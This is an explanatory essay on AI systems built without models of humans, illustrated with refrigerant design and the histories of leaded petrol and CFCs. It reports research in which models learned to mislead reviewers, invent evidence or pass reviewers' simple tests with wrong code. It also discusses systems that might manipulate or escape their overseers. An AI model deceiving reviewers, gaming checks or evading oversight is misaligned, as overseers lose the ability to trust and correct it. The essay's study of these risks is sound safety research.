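# Harm to people from engineering AI that does not know people exist

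## Design systems that do not know people exist

A human-blind system is an AI system whose builders have kept it from having a model of humans, meaning any information that would let it predict what people think, want, approve of or do. In the strict version, it has no information that humans exist at all. The idea comes from AI safety research, where several writers have proposed very capable systems that would understand physics, chemistry and engineering but not their makers, mainly because a system that cannot predict people would struggle to deceive them. People would give such a system an engineering problem and it would produce a solution, but that solution could be unsafe to live with. If the system has no information about lungs, nothing in its calculations steers it away from a gas that damages them.

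### A request for a better refrigerant

A refrigerant is the fluid that circulates in an air conditioner, absorbing heat indoors as it evaporates and releasing it outdoors as it condenses. Most current refrigerants are hydrofluorocarbons, potent greenhouse gases that governments have agreed to phase down. An engineer might therefore ask a design system for a better one. Without a model of humans, the system cannot infer what the engineer means by "better", so the engineer has to replace the word with physical data, an objective, constraints and a simulator.

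McLinden, Brown and colleagues (2017) describe a search of this kind in *Limited options for low-global-warming-potential refrigerants*. People ran the search, not an AI system, but their method gives an example of each ingredient. The physical data came from PubChem, a public database of more than 60 million chemical structures.

An objective is the quantity that an optimizer tries to make as large or as small as possible. For a refrigerant the natural choice is the coefficient of performance, the heat that the fluid removes divided by the work that the compressor does:

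COP = (h₁ − h₄) / (h₂ − h₁)

Here h₁ and h₂ are the fluid's enthalpy (roughly, its heat content per kilogram) as it enters and leaves the compressor, and h₄ is its enthalpy as it enters the evaporator.

A constraint is a condition that a design must meet, whatever the effect on the objective. McLinden and colleagues kept only molecules with at most 18 atoms, all drawn from a set of eight elements, which left 184,000. They then required a critical temperature (the temperature above which no amount of pressure will liquefy a gas) between 320 and 420 kelvin. They also required a global warming potential below 1,000, meaning less than 1,000 times the warming effect of the same mass of carbon dioxide over a century. These two requirements left 138 molecules.

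PubChem had no figures for these two properties for the vast majority of the molecules, so the team estimated them from molecular structure. The estimates are part of the simulator, a computer model of the world that scores designs before anyone builds them. The rest of the simulator modelled the refrigeration cycle, with the evaporator at 10 °C and the condenser at 40 °C. In an idealised cycle, with a perfect compressor and no pressure drops, the more efficient fluids had less cooling capacity per cubic metre of vapour. When the team modelled realistic compressors and heat exchangers, that trade-off disappeared and the fluids' ranking changed.

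The system searches for the design x that maximizes the objective f(x) while keeping the constraint functions g₁(x), g₂(x) and so on within their limits. The simulator computes f and every g. A property that is in neither the objective nor a constraint does not affect the choice, unless it varies with a property that is.

A search for new refrigerants doesn't account for toxicity until somebody adds it as a criterion, which turned out to be hard. The team tried a software tool from the US Environmental Protection Agency, but it rated perfluoroisobutene, an extremely toxic compound, as less lethal than R-134a, a refrigerant of very low toxicity. So they went through the published safety data by hand and removed molecules containing either of two chemical groups that they judged likely to make a fluid toxic. After the checks for stability, toxicity and performance, 27 fluids remained. Ammonia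 had the best efficiency, 5.5% above R-410A, the dominant refrigerant in small air conditioners. Ammonia is itself toxic, which the team knew and could weigh. A system with efficiency as its objective and no toxicity constraint would rank ammonia first on that list, and this would be the correct answer to the request as stated.

### Three proposals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, proposed a "behaviorist genie". Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, defines it as an AI that cannot model minds in more detail than some approved class of models allows. The restricted minds include those of the programmers and of any distant superintelligence or alien civilisation. The restriction would also make it somewhat harder for the genie to improve itself. The genie would still be extremely good with material objects. Arbital's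 *Task-directed AGI*, a companion entry, mentions the ability to invent and deploy nanotechnology.

The *Behaviorist genie* entry sketches two ways to build such a genie. In the first, the system detects internally when a problem is becoming one about minds, and passes it to a set of permitted models. In the second, programmers assemble the system from algorithms they understand, leave out self-improvement, and give it little ability to model people. The first way needs a test that reliably detects when the AI is modelling a human or any of the many things humans have partly affected, such as roads, prices, and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air.

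K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on molecular nanotechnology, proposed a different approach in *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015; "MDL" stands for minimum description length). He assumed that AI systems had already begun to improve themselves rapidly, that nobody could read their contents, and that people would use them anyway because of commercial pressure. He suggested having such a system produce the most compact learner it could that was still able to learn. Vocabulary, history and plans about the outside world take up space and add nothing to a general ability to learn, so compression should remove them. Engineers would then teach each copy of this nearly empty learner one audited specialty, and restart it from a saved state after each task so that information from one job does not carry over to the next.

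His appendix shows how such specialists could make up an engineering department. A "chat-and-sketch bot" talks with the user, and it has to know the user's language and preferences. It passes diagrams and tables of performance criteria to a specification generator, which turns them into a formal and essentially physical description of the task. Behind that interface, design generators propose candidates, evaluators score them with the help of a simulation server, and a curator stores the good ones in a catalogue for later use. Another specialist translates the results for the user. Only the inner components are human-blind, and they have all of the engineering competence.

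The interface can report that a requirement is ambiguous, that it conflicts with another, or that no design can satisfy it, but not that the user forgot to mention a requirement.

The most recent and simplest of these proposals is "STEM AI", which Hubinger (2020), then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would use transparency tools, which inspect what a neural network computes, to make sure that the model reasons about nothing outside this sandbox. Hubinger notes that such a model could still create other models that reason about the world beyond the sandbox. He still expects large benefits, and names protein folding and nanotechnology as problems that could make the whole effort worthwhile,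 but he doubts that the best such systems would be harmless by default.

### Degrees of ignorance

These proposals would leave a system ignorant of different things, and the differences matter for safety.

A system can have no model of minds and still know a lot about human bodies. The definition of the behaviorist genie does not exclude knowledge of anatomy or toxicology. Such a genie could compute the concentration at which a gas stops a heart without being able to predict that anyone would object. An engineer who wants a non-toxic refrigerant can therefore ask it for one in roughly those words.

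If the system also lacks a model of bodies, the engineer has to translate the safety requirement into a number or a list of forbidden chemical groups, like the two that McLinden and colleagues excluded. The system can apply the list perfectly but has no way to extend it to a new molecule that poisons people by some other route. McLinden and colleagues warn that the absence of one of their groups does not show that a molecule has low toxicity. Drexler's inner specialists would probably lack a model of bodies, at least for work such as aircraft design, because their teachers would have no reason to include medicine. STEM AI might or might not have one. Hubinger lists curing major illnesses among its possible benefits, and it is difficult to see how a system could do that without biology.

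The strict version, with no information that humans exist, is much harder to achieve. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), which Hubinger cites as the fuller case for AI without human models, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant observe that even tasks that seem independent of people contain some information about where they came from. A request to design a city's transit system can hardly avoid describing passengers, and abstract puzzles carry information about whoever composed them. The refrigerant request also contains clues. Its temperatures of 10 °C and 40 °C suit most air conditioners in North America, Europe and Japan, and a limit on flammability would be an odd requirement if nobody lived near the machine.

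Another Arbital entry, *Epistemic exclusion*, illustrates the general difficulty with the example of trying to make an AI that predicts everything else in the world very well but has no information about what is in your basement. Because most facts connect to many others, an AI under pressure to predict accurately would probably end up with something that does the same job as a model of the basement without technically being one. Drexler is more hopeful in some areas. For instance, no system could work out the vocabulary of Chinese from sources that contain no language. But he grants that it may be extraordinarily hard to judge what a system could infer from samples of informal knowledge about the world.

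A system might infer from its task stream that something sets the tasks and prefers certain temperatures. Such a leak would already break a guarantee of strict ignorance, but it would offer people little protection, because the system would still be far from knowing that whatever sets the tasks breathes.

### Design tools and agents

How much a system's ignorance of people matters also depends on what the system can do. A design tool only outputs a design, and people then decide whether to build it. An agent acts directly in the world to reach a goal. Drexler describes a risky agent that acquires broad knowledge of the world, forms long-range goals, makes plans of global scope and carries them out. His low-risk tool explores solutions to a given problem, computes with the resources people have assigned to it, and finishes by delivering an answer.

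Arbital's terms for kinds of AI come partly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An oracle only answers questions, a genie follows orders of limited scope, and a sovereign pursues long-term goals on its own. A design tool is close to an oracle whose answers are blueprints. The behaviorist genie is an agent because it might deploy the nanotechnology as well as design it, and an agent's plans can take effect without going through an engineer.

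The boundary is not sharp. Drexler lists it among his open questions and warns that reasoning from ends to means lies on a continuum that includes both circuit design and strategic planning. He adds that engineers could combine safe specialist systems into one whose abilities nobody had effectively limited. Also, if people build an autonomous factory from a human-blind tool's plans, the factory will be an agent with whatever gaps the plans contained.

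### Human-blind systems in 2026

None of the general-purpose frontier models of 2026 is even partly human-blind. Their developers train them on huge amounts of human writing, and Kumar and Garrabrant had already noted that an AI is likely to acquire models of humans by training on text and video made by people. An anonymous commenter on Arbital's genie entry wrote that it would be "shocking" if people gave up so much usefulness for safety, and so far nobody has.

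Narrow scientific models come closest, and a recent one happens to design refrigerants. Goldszal, Calanzone and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery of Sustainable Refrigerants through Physics-Informed RL Fine-Tuning of Sequence Models*, built a system called Refgen that writes molecules as strings of characters. They started from Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on about 37 million molecular strings. Then they applied reinforcement learning, in which the model produces candidates and training shifts it towards those that score well. The score combines five parts:

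| Part of the score | Weight |
|---|---|
| Efficiency and cooling capacity | 0.40 |
| Critical temperature | 0.40 |
| Size of the molecule | 0.10 |
| Global warming potential | 0.05 |
| Flammability | 0.05 |

The sum is then multiplied by a factor that favours novelty. A molecule with the worst possible results for both warming and flammability can still get 0.90 of the weighted score, which gives no weight to toxicity.

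Goldszal and colleagues filtered the molecules after generating them. They discarded those outside fixed limits on efficiency, critical temperature, warming potential and flammability, and those with the two groups that McLinden's team had excluded. Of 1,024,000 generated strings, 894 unique molecules passed. One of them has a predicted coefficient of performance of 6.71, a warming potential of 3.95 and a low flammability rating, but none of these figures indicates whether a person could safely breathe it. The team lists toxicity as a property to add in future, but explains that it is very difficult to estimate because workplace safety panels set exposure limits for refrigerants one molecule at a time, with no clear formula. The team had not yet tested any candidate in a laboratory.

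The simulator also caused problems. As training moved the model away from its starting molecules, it tended to generate radicals, which are molecules with an unpaired electron. These had good predicted properties but are very unstable in practice. The team noticed this in a later analysis and changed the score to reject radicals.

Refgen as a whole is not human-blind, because Llama learned from human text before it learned any chemistry. Its chemical training data also reflect human interests, since one source is a drug discovery database and another is a collection of compounds from patents. The separate models that do the scoring are much closer to human-blind. They learned from molecules and measurements, with about 8,000 molecules for critical temperature and about 1,000 for flammability. Llama's original training data may well have included sentences about poisonous gases, but this made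 no difference to the search because no part of the score rewarded using that information. A system can therefore behave as if it were human-blind even when only its objective is.

### How harm can arise

A human-blind system can lead to harm to people in five ways. The engineer may leave a constraint out of the request, such as a ban on toxic fluids. The simulator may be wrong about some designs, and an optimizer that searches widely will tend to select those designs, a failure known as model exploitation. Other people may injure someone with a design that works as intended. The reviewers who decide whether to build a design may miss a hazard, and the system lacks the information to warn them. If the system is an agent, its own actions may hurt people whom it represents only as physical obstacles or does not represent at all.

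## The case that such systems are safer

Kumar and Garrabrant argue that giving an AI system a model of humans creates worse risks than leaving it out. In their view, a system with such a model can use it to manipulate people, a software bug in that system can do more damage, and people have less reason to trust their own approval of its work. They do not present the case as decisive, and Garrabrant later changed his mind about which part of it matters most.

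Proponents distinguish what people would want after careful thought from the procedures people use to judge whether they have got it, such as saying yes or no to a proposal. A model of humans captures the procedures. A neural network might predict very accurately whether a person would approve of a described outcome. A system that uses this network to choose outcomes will find ones that people approve of, including some that they would reject if they knew more.

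### Manipulation

A system whose goals differ from its makers' might hide its activity, break into computers they believe are secure, or talk them out of switching it off. All of this is much easier with a good model of human psychology, which the system can use to predict what mistakes people will make, which loopholes they will overlook and how they will react. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a system that models people accurately is only a small change away from one that uses the model to manipulate them. An AI that designs refrigerants and has no information about its operators could hardly write them a reassuring message.

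This protection lasts only while the system remains ignorant of people. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considered a related idea in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021). He wanted to train an AI to answer questions honestly, but it might score equally well by predicting what a human would say. Hiding all information about people would prevent it from reusing a model of humans to do this. Christiano thought that some information would inevitably leak, because human artifacts show how people reason and which concepts come naturally to them. He called the general approach "security through obscurity", since its safety depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated learner.

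It would also be hard to check whether facts about people had leaked into the system. A comment under Christiano's post describes training a second network to extract such facts from the first network's internal states, while rewarding the first when the second fails. But if the second network already contains the facts, its success isn't evidence that the first does too. If developers keep the second from learning them by limiting its time or computing power, the first may be able to hide them from it.

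Some attacks may not need knowledge of human psychology. During a February 2021 discussion between Garrabrant and Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, an audience member pointed out that a system that understands agents in general might attack whoever controls its computer without knowing that they are human. Garrabrant replied that reasoning about agents already worried him, though less than reasoning about people.

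Shah accepted most of the manipulation argument for systems somewhat more intelligent than people. He was much more worried about relying on ignorance to keep far more intelligent systems safe. If such a system had goals, it would probably seek more resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world. It would find people there and might learn enough to turn against them before they noticed. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on human-blind systems forever. The manipulation argument is therefore best read as a case for using them for a limited time, on tasks that do not require the most capable system possible.

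### Bugs

Even if researchers worked out how to build a safe AI in theory, programmers might make mistakes in the code. Kumar and Garrabrant want every system that is close to the intended design but contains some error to be safe as well. A bug changes how a system's behaviour depends on its knowledge. If that knowledge includes nothing about human preferences, the faulty behaviour cannot depend on them either.

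Their toy example is an objective with the wrong sign. A system meant to satisfy human preferences would then try to frustrate them, while a system meant to solve puzzles would only avoid solving them. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports a real case. The team was training a language model to continue text in ways that human raters liked, and a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. Flipping the reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of a penalty for drifting from the original model, so the output stayed fluent. The team had told raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, and the model quickly learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the training and found out when it had finished. In a search for efficient refrigerants, the same mistake would most likely have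 led only to a very inefficient one.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that if a powerful system accurately represents human values and acts on them, someone could threaten to harm people to get what they want from it. A system whose goals concern only puzzles gives nobody this reason to threaten people. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and that a system that predicts people may be more likely to develop parts that act like agents with goals of their own, though they think this second effect is small.

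All of this concerns the very worst outcomes, which depend on information about what people value. A bug could also make a system solve puzzles without limit. Kumar and Garrabrant say only that this seems better than a system pursuing something closer to human preferences without limit. People could still die if such a system took the resources they live on.

Adding a safety constraint helps protect people from a bad specification, but it also creates another way for a bug to harm them. For example, when engineers add a toxicity limit to a refrigerant search, they give the system a little information about what harms people. If a bug flips the sign of that limit, the system will search for poisons.

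### Independent audits

Suppose people use an AI system to design mass transit for a new city. They run it in isolation on data about an invented city, then on more unusual data to see whether it still works. The designs look reasonable and come with metrics and supporting arguments. The people must then decide whether to run the AI system on the real city's data and build the result.

Kumar and Garrabrant say that how much we trust a transit system designed by an AI should depend on whether the AI has a model of humans. If it does, they expect the design to be suited partly to good transit and partly to winning approval. Human reviewers are poorly placed to notice where these differ, because the AI has learned to satisfy their judgement. An AI with no model of humans cannot aim at their judgement, so their approval is better evidence that the design is good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare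 the AI that models humans to a student who prepares for an exam from past papers. The student's mark reflects skill at passing exams and is weaker evidence of knowledge than the mark of someone who studied the material.

They give no numbers, but some invented ones show how large the effect could be. Suppose that 10% of candidate designs are good, and that reviewers pass 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 100 candidates, they pass 9 good designs and 9 bad ones, so a passed design is good half the time. Now suppose that the system has learned to please the reviewers, who pass 60% of the bad designs. They pass 9 good designs and 54 bad ones, and a passed design is good only about 14% of the time. In general:

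P(good | passed) = ga / (ga + (1 − g)b)

Here g is the share of candidates that are good, a is the share of good candidates that reviewers pass, and b is the share of bad candidates they pass. Kumar and Garrabrant claim that a model of humans raises b.

Experimental evidence supports this. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that trains a model to produce outputs people rate highly. They trained a small language model, which answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, to score well with a predictor of human judgements. Reviewers then had three minutes to decide whether each answer was correct, and earned more for correct decisions. Training raised the share of answers they approved by 6.0 percentage points but barely improved the answers' accuracy.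 The share of wrong answers they approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The model had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence and to make consistent but untrue arguments.

If we put these two values of b into the formula and keep the other invented numbers, a passed design is good 20% of the time before the training and 13% after it. The drop is smaller than in the first illustration, mainly because these reviewers passed so many wrong answers even before the training. A team reviewing a transit system would have far more than three minutes, but even experts can miss many errors. *EduPanel* (2026) tested an AI system that rates teaching videos. The researchers planted errors in its ratings, and experts caught 44% of them while objecting to 10% of the correct ratings. Nobody had trained a system to make these errors convincing. With the same 10% of good candidates, the experts' rates would make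 a passed design good about 15% of the time. The value of an independent audit therefore depends heavily on how good the auditors are at finding faults.

A second experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests that a system can learn to pass an audit without learning anything about the auditors. They had too few human ratings of computer programs to train a model to predict them, but a pilot study showed that reviewers often checked a program with a few simple tests. So they rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. No human rated the model's programs during this training, but the share of wrong programs that reviewers accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. The model wrote programs that were harder to read and partly wrong but still passed the reviewers' tests.

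The model in this experiment had already learned from code written by people, so it was not human-blind. Still, the score only measured whether programs passed two tests, and this was enough to favour programs that would get past reviewers. The same could happen with a human-blind system if the transit reviewers checked its designs in the simulator it had used to produce them. Such an audit would not be independent, even if the system had no information that reviewers exist.

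A human-blind system that outputs only drawings and measurements would also have fewer ways to persuade anyone. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged answers from an AI that was right half the time, and they accepted more of the answers when they also saw the AI's reasoning or an explanation it had written afterwards. Explanations that gave the points for and against an answer led to the least false trust. Drexler's proposed engineering department, however, includes a separate component that translates results for the user and needs to know the user's language. If developers trained that component on user satisfaction, it could make a poor design sound convincing even though the system that produced the design knew nothing about people.

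Kumar and Garrabrant concede that ignorance doesn't remove the problem entirely. When reviewers reject a flawed design, engineers will probably debug the system and try again, and this favours systems whose flaws escape the reviewers. In the first set of invented numbers, reviewers passed 18 of 100 candidates, and half of these were good. If the engineers adjusted the system until it produced only designs like those 18, reviewers would pass everything, but half of what they passed would still be bad. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker than the pressure inside a system that models people, because it operates only when somebody carries out an audit, while a system with a model of humans can optimise against that model all the time.

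### What the ignorance costs

Human-blind systems may produce fewer good candidates than systems that model people, though the comparison so far has assumed equal numbers. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that an explicit specification usually leaves out things people care about, and that this is one motive for building systems that work out what people want. A human-blind system has only the explicit specification to go on. They say their approach needs people, or other systems without models of humans, to turn useful tasks into well-specified ones, and that nobody knows how to do this in complex domains.

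Shah made a stronger version of this point in response to their essay. A system could behave in a huge number of ways, and picking out the behaviour people would find useful takes a lot of information about what they want. He concluded that avoiding models of humans necessarily limits how useful a system can be.

A system that models people may produce a larger share of good designs, which could cancel the advantage that the audit argument gives human-blind systems. Suppose 40% of its designs are good, and reviewers pass 90% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones. Out of every 100 designs, they will pass 36 good ones and 36 bad ones, so half of the passed designs are good. The share was the same for the human-blind system, which produced only 10% good designs but had reviewers who were harder to fool. Nobody has measured these shares for real systems of either kind. The audit argument therefore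 shows that approval is stronger evidence for a human-blind system's designs, but not that the approved designs are more likely to be good.

### Overseeing a system's reasoning

By the time of his conversation with Shah, Garrabrant thought that the 2019 essay had left out the strongest reason for avoiding models of humans. He had come to think mainly about what overseers could detect by looking inside a system. He suggested that with perhaps 20 years of hard work, people might learn to distinguish a system that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people. But he saw no hope of telling whether a system was thinking about people to help them or to manipulate them. So he would forbid systems from thinking about people at all, since overseers might be able to detect violations of that rule.

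Shah agreed that it is harder to oversee a system whose proper work resembles manipulation, but he was much more optimistic about oversight. He also pointed out that oversight can give a system information about people, which is a drawback for anyone who wants it to be human-blind. If people train a physics system only on whether its results are correct, it gets little information about them. If they also train it on whether they approve of how it reached those results, their judgements will give it information about how they think. Shah guessed that this might increase the human information in a physics system tenfold, though he admitted that he had made up the number. For a system that works in sales or marketing, he guessed an increase of about 1%, because the task already involves so much information about people.

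Developers who want to keep a system ignorant of people may therefore have to give up correcting its reasoning. The system would have to learn to reason by a process like evolution, and might end up reasoning in ways that people don't understand. Garrabrant accepted that this was a serious risk, but was not sure whether it was larger or smaller than the risk of manipulation. He argued that researchers should study both because they are so different. Shah thought that human oversight could be good enough to prevent manipulation, and that it was worth more than the ignorance the system would lose. He said, loosely, that a plan built on such oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work as one built on systems that do not model people. He would still prefer developers to apply AI to physics and engineering rather than to sales and marketing.

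People can inspect a system's reasoning without giving it any information, provided they don't train it on what they see. This is close to what Garrabrant had in mind, and to Hubinger's suggestion of using transparency tools to keep STEM AI within its sandbox. Garrabrant's argument is strongest if, for a long time, such tools can detect a model of humans but cannot distinguish honest from manipulative thinking. With weaker tools, developers could not confirm that the system lacked a model of humans, and with better ones they would have much less need to keep the system ignorant.

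### Flaws that nobody can see

An audit can also fail because the reviewer and the designer make the same mistake. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, had one language model write short programs while another judged them. A simple search kept the two highest-scoring programs from each batch and used them to prompt the next. The score combined the judge's mark with the results of a set of tests. A separate set of tests, hidden from the search, measured whether the programs were correct.

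One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. In one run, 90 of 96 programs scored highly with the judge but failed the hidden tests, and in another run 93 did. The winning program merged intervals such as 1–2 and 3–4, which do not touch. The judge gave it full marks and cited the faulty line as a reason. When Gozel asked the judge to solve the problem itself, it succeeded once in three attempts and made versions of the same mistake. A smaller model solved the problem every time, and when it served as the judge, 4 of 96 programs scored highly but failed the hidden tests.

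Gozel then had the original judge write its own solution before it saw any candidates, and accept only programs that matched it. This removed the problem on the interval task, where the judge's solution was correct. On another task its solution was wrong, and the number of faulty programs with high scores rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75.

The experiment was small, with four tasks and an AI judge instead of human reviewers. The faulty programs also scored well from the first round, so the search did not have to find ways to fool the judge. In most runs, the programs scored well because the judge made the same error they did.

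A human-blind system and its reviewers could both miss the same flaw. Suppose the transit design uses a material that will slowly poison passengers, and nobody knows this yet. The system has no reason to avoid the material, and the reviewers have no reason to object to it. Kumar and Garrabrant's case covers targeted harm, whose method depends on knowing about people, and designs that succeed by deceiving their reviewers. It does not address flaws that neither the designer nor the reviewers can see. If 10% of candidate designs are good, the rest have such a flaw, and the reviewers pass 90% of each group, then 10% of the passed designs are good, so the review has added no information.

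## Unforeseen and disregarded harm: leaded petrol and CFCs

Long before AI could design anything, engineers spread products around the world after reviewers had missed or dismissed their dangers. Thomas Midgley Jr. (1889–1944), an American engineer at General Motors, played a major part in developing two of them, leaded petrol and a family of refrigerants called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Both met their specifications. The lead additive stopped engines from knocking, and CFCs chilled food without poisoning the household when they leaked. People in the 1920s knew far more about the danger of lead than about the danger of CFCs. The two cases therefore have different implications for a system with no information about people, although writers often treat them as one lesson about careless invention.

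### Three states of knowledge

A harm is unforeseeable at a given date if no investigation possible then would have revealed it. It is discoverable if suitable methods existed but nobody used them. It is disregarded if somebody with influence over the decision had good evidence of the harm and went ahead anyway.

Greater care does little against an unforeseeable harm, though slower adoption may limit the damage. Preventing a discoverable harm requires somebody to look for it. More information about a disregarded harm helps only if the people who have it also have the power and the incentive to act.

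A harm can pass through all three states while the product is on sale, and one product can cause several harms that are in different states. The state also depends on who is trying to foresee the harm. Physicians have known for two thousand years that lead is poisonous, but a system whose data contained no medicine could not learn this by studying engines, so the danger would be practically unforeseeable to it.

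### Engine knock

In a petrol engine, a piston compresses a mixture of fuel and air, a spark ignites it, and a flame spreads across the cylinder. Sometimes the mixture ahead of the flame gets so hot that it ignites by itself, and the sudden jump in pressure makes a metallic rattle. This is called knock, and it wastes fuel and can damage the engine.

Knock limited the compression ratio r, which is the cylinder's volume with the piston at the bottom divided by its volume with the piston at the top. In an idealised petrol engine the efficiency η depends only on this ratio and on γ, a property of the gas that is about 1.4 for air:

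η = 1 − 1 / r^(γ − 1)

A compression ratio of 4 gives an efficiency of 43%, and a ratio of 8 gives 56%. Real engines are considerably less efficient, but they also improve as the ratio rises. A fuel that did not knock would therefore allow more powerful engines that burned less fuel.

In December 1921, after years of testing other substances, Midgley's team found that tetraethyl lead suppressed knock. One part in 1,300 parts of petrol was enough. Each molecule is a lead atom bonded to four ethyl groups, which allow the lead to dissolve in the fuel. The bonds are weak, so the molecule breaks apart in the hot cylinder and releases lead, some of which turns into lead oxide. The lead and its oxide then remove the radicals whose chain reactions would otherwise ignite the mixture too early.

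The lead additive was cheap, and General Motors could patent it. Ethanol also prevented engine knock, but General Motors and the oil companies could not expect much profit from it. The companies sold the new product as "Ethyl" and kept the word "lead" out of their reports and advertising.

Lead oxide would soon have fouled the engine, so the manufacturers added 1,2-dichloroethane and 1,2-dibromoethane. These convert the lead into chloride and bromide compounds that leave through the exhaust as vapour. The engineers thus protected engines from lead deposits by releasing the lead into the street. American petrol contained roughly 8 million tonnes of lead between 1926 and 1985, and about three quarters of it probably went into the air.

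### The deaths of 1924 and Kehoe's rule

Midgley received warnings about tetraethyl lead as early as 1922. The following year he took a long holiday in Miami to recover from lead poisoning. Two workers died at a pilot plant in Dayton, Ohio, and eight more at a New Jersey plant run by the chemical company DuPont. In 1924 Standard Oil of New Jersey opened another plant at Bayway, where five people died within two months and other workers suffered hallucinations. At a press conference on 30 October, Midgley poured the liquid over his hands, inhaled its vapour for a minute and said he could do this every day without harm. New Jersey ordered the Bayway plant to close a few days later.

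Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and an authority on gases, warned that leaded petrol endangered the public as well as factory workers. In an April 1925 speech quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, he predicted that lead poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. He thought the real question was whether the government would follow scientific advice or let companies put profit first.

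A federal hearing on 20 May 1925 decided the matter in practice. Robert Kehoe, a doctor whom General Motors had hired to study the health of its lead workers, spoke for the companies. He said they would stop selling the additive if somebody could show that it was actually dangerous, but that nobody should give up so valuable a product because of opinions rather than facts. Historians call this the Kehoe rule.

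The rule differs sharply from ordinary cost–benefit reasoning. Let p be the probability that a product does serious harm, H the size of that harm, and B the product's benefit, measured in the same units. Someone who weighs expected costs would withdraw the product when

pH > B

Under the Kehoe rule, the size of H makes no difference until critics have raised p to nearly 1. If p is 10% and H is 50 times B, the expected harm is five times the benefit, but the company may go on selling. It also has little reason to pay for research that could raise p.

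The Surgeon General appointed a committee, which examined about 250 people, including drivers and garage workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might eventually cause less obvious diseases and recommended that the government continue the investigation. Production restarted in 1926, and the government left most of the later research to the industry. Kehoe's laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, which General Motors, DuPont and the Ethyl Corporation funded, dominated the field for four decades. In 1966 Kehoe told a Senate hearing that his laboratory had been the only source of new information.

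Leaded petrol therefore did at least two kinds of harm. The companies knew about the factory poisonings and disregarded them, though they later introduced controls that made the work safer. In 1925, the slow harm from exhaust fumes was suspected but not proven. Proving it would have been difficult with the instruments of the time, since the effects of low doses are subtle, but Henderson had stated the hypothesis and the committee had recommended the study. This harm was discoverable, but it went undiscovered for decades, partly because those who controlled the research had an interest in not finding it.

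### Lead in the blood

Kehoe found lead in everybody he examined and concluded that some is normal in the human body. He also held that low levels are harmless. Clair Patterson, a geochemist, came to the subject because lead from the surroundings kept contaminating his samples while he was measuring lead isotopes to work out the age of the solar system. In *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man* (1965), he argued that industry had raised the lead in a typical American's body to about 100 times its natural level. In his view, Kehoe had found lead in everybody because the same pollution had reached them all.

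The US Environmental Protection Agency issued its first health-based limit on lead in petrol in December 1973, almost half a century after Henderson's speech. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, recall drafting it and say that such decisions need, among other things, advice from independent scientists. New American cars from the 1975 model year generally used catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, and lead ruins the catalyst. Part of the early fall in lead therefore came from the need to protect the converters rather than from concern about lead's effects on health, although the converters were there because of limits on air pollution.

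The phase-out provided the evidence that the 1925 committee had lacked. A national survey found that the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by about 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely following the decline in refineries' use of lead. Americans were also taking in less lead from paint and food cans, so the timing alone does not prove that petrol was the cause. But countries removed lead from petrol at different times and saw similar falls, and *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline*, a case study from New Zealand, concludes that petrol was probably the major factor.

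Other studies linked lead to harm at levels far below those that had killed factory workers. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and his colleagues reported that children with more lead in their shed milk teeth scored about four points lower on an IQ test than children with less, after adjustment for differences between their families. According to the systematic review *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, the additive caused disordered behaviour and lower intelligence in millions of children, and premature deaths from heart and kidney disease in millions of adults.

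Peter Tsai and Thomas Hatfield estimated in 2011 that removing lead from petrol worldwide was preventing about 1.2 million premature deaths and the loss of 322 million IQ points each year. Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben calculated in 2022 that the American population of 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points to leaded petrol, or 2.6 per person. Both calculations combine estimates of past exposure with estimates of the damage that a given dose does, so either could be much too high or too low. Even if the true harm were a tenth of these estimates, the additive would be one of the most harmful products ever sold.

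Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021. Many small aircraft still burn it.

### A refrigerant that was safe to breathe

Refrigerators of the late 1920s used gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide, chloromethane and propane. Some were toxic, others were flammable or explosive, and a leak in a kitchen could kill people in the home. Frigidaire, the refrigerator division of General Motors, wanted a refrigerant that was non-toxic, non-flammable and stable enough to circulate for years without decomposing.

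Midgley worked on the problem with the chemist Albert Henne. They concentrated on carbon compounds containing halogens, the group of elements that includes fluorine and chlorine, because these compounds evaporate easily and tend to be inert. Midgley and Henne correctly thought that the carbon-fluorine bond was too strong for the molecule to release dangerous products such as hydrogen fluoride, although many chemists assumed that anything containing fluorine would be poisonous. They chose dichlorodifluoromethane, CCl₂F₂, the first of the refrigerants sold as Freon. In 1930 Midgley demonstrated it to an audience of chemists by inhaling a lungful and blowing out a candle.

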